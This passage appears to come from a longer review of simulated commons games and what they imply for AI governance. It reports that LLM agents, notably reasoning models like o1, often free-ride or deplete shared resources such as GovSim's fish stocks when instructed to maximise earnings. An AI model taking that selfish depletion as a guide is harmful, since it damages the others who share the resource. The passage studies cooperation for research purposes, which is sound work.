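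Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of what they took. Groups lasted much longer when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The prompt, as given in the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), includes a warning that stocks will fall next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Agents therefore receive an already calculated limit as well as a moral idea, and either could explain the improvement.

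These models are now old. Stronger ones should do better if the trouble is bad arithmetic, but a model that reasons better may also be more likely to work out that it gains by taking more. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University reported evidence of this in 2025. In a single-round public-goods game, GPT-4o shared its points 96% of the time, while o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, shared them only 20% of the time. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less.

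David Guzman Piedrahita, Zhijing Jin and colleagues got a similar result that year in a repeated game with a sanctioning institution. The models could choose to join a group that let members spend their own points to punish or reward one another. Some ordinary models built and kept up a high level of cooperation, while o1 and related reasoning models often did badly.

Work from 2026 is consistent with this. Without any cooperation mechanism, the models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments cooperated very little, and every team in Guo, Fang and colleagues' Harvest game used up the orchard, although those teams couldn't talk. The models evidently contain information about human norms, but it has little effect on their behavior when their instructions are to earn as much as possible.

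Tewolde and colleagues' models did cooperate well once they had contracts, probably because the program enforced the contracts and no player had to give up points to do so. In the sanctioning game, a player had to give up points to punish a free-rider, and a careful reasoner would rather leave that to others. This comparison is rough, since the two studies used different models and games, but it suggests that automatic enforcement matters more when players are cleverer.

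### Can small simulations inform large institutions?

The main argument for simulations is that researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Perolat and colleagues could switch off the beam without changing the orchard, the agents or the training, so they knew that the beam made the difference. Nobody can rerun real events with one cause removed. There are also very few historical cases of rivals racing towards a technology that might destroy them both, while researchers can simulate as many as they want.

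*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* adds two points in favour. Game theorists usually begin with a list of strategies, but designers of learning agents only attach rewards to events such as eating an apple, so the agents can find strategies nobody had thought of. The games also take place in space and time. Real fishing communities tend to regulate where, when and how people fish more often than how much they catch, and a table of payoffs cannot represent such rules. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a rule about when a company may use a model, and a simulation could help find loopholes in it before a legislature passed it.

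One reason it is risky to apply these results to companies and armies is that they change easily with the details of the game. Cooperative agents of one type did better than selfish ones in open Harvest, but far worse once walls divided the map into rooms. Two teams also drew different payoff curves for Harvest and disagreed about whether it involves greed at all.

Researchers also choose the agents' motives, often by hand and with the desired result in mind. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior* mentions at least six that have produced cooperation in the game Cleanup, including guilt, a taste for influence, a concern for reputation, and a tendency to copy how nice others are. Because so many different motives work in Cleanup, we can't infer from success there which of them matters among people. Researchers then search for the weights on these motives that work best, but nobody can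 adjust the motives of a company's board that way.

An experiment in the same paper, which let evolution set the strength of the agents' motives, bears on whether such motives would last. Altruistic motives did not evolve when an agent's success depended only on its own reward, but they could evolve when the members of a group succeeded or failed together. Investors and customers choose companies mostly on their individual results, so a company that starts with altruistic aims may be under steady pressure to drop them.

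These objections weaken some conclusions more than others. An experiment in which a mechanism works shows only that it can work under those conditions. A failure of cooperation is more informative if the game is easier than the real problem. In GovSim, agents knew the growth rate of the fish, saw each other's catches and could talk every month, and most models still fished the lake to collapse. However, people have resources that the agents lacked, such as courts and long acquaintance, so a failure in simulation is a warning but doesn't prove that people would fail too.

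A more direct approach would be to train agents in a simulated developer race, which none of the race studies described earlier did. Such a study could give agents limited computing power to divide between speed and safety, partial views of each other's progress, and a prize for finishing first. Researchers could then add inspections or fines one at a time.

Such an experiment would still restart after every catastrophe, so its agents would learn from disasters that no real developer could survive. Melting Pot suggests a partial remedy: researchers could train the agents on many kinds of races in which mistakes are survivable, then put them in an unfamiliar race with unfamiliar rivals and score only the first attempt.
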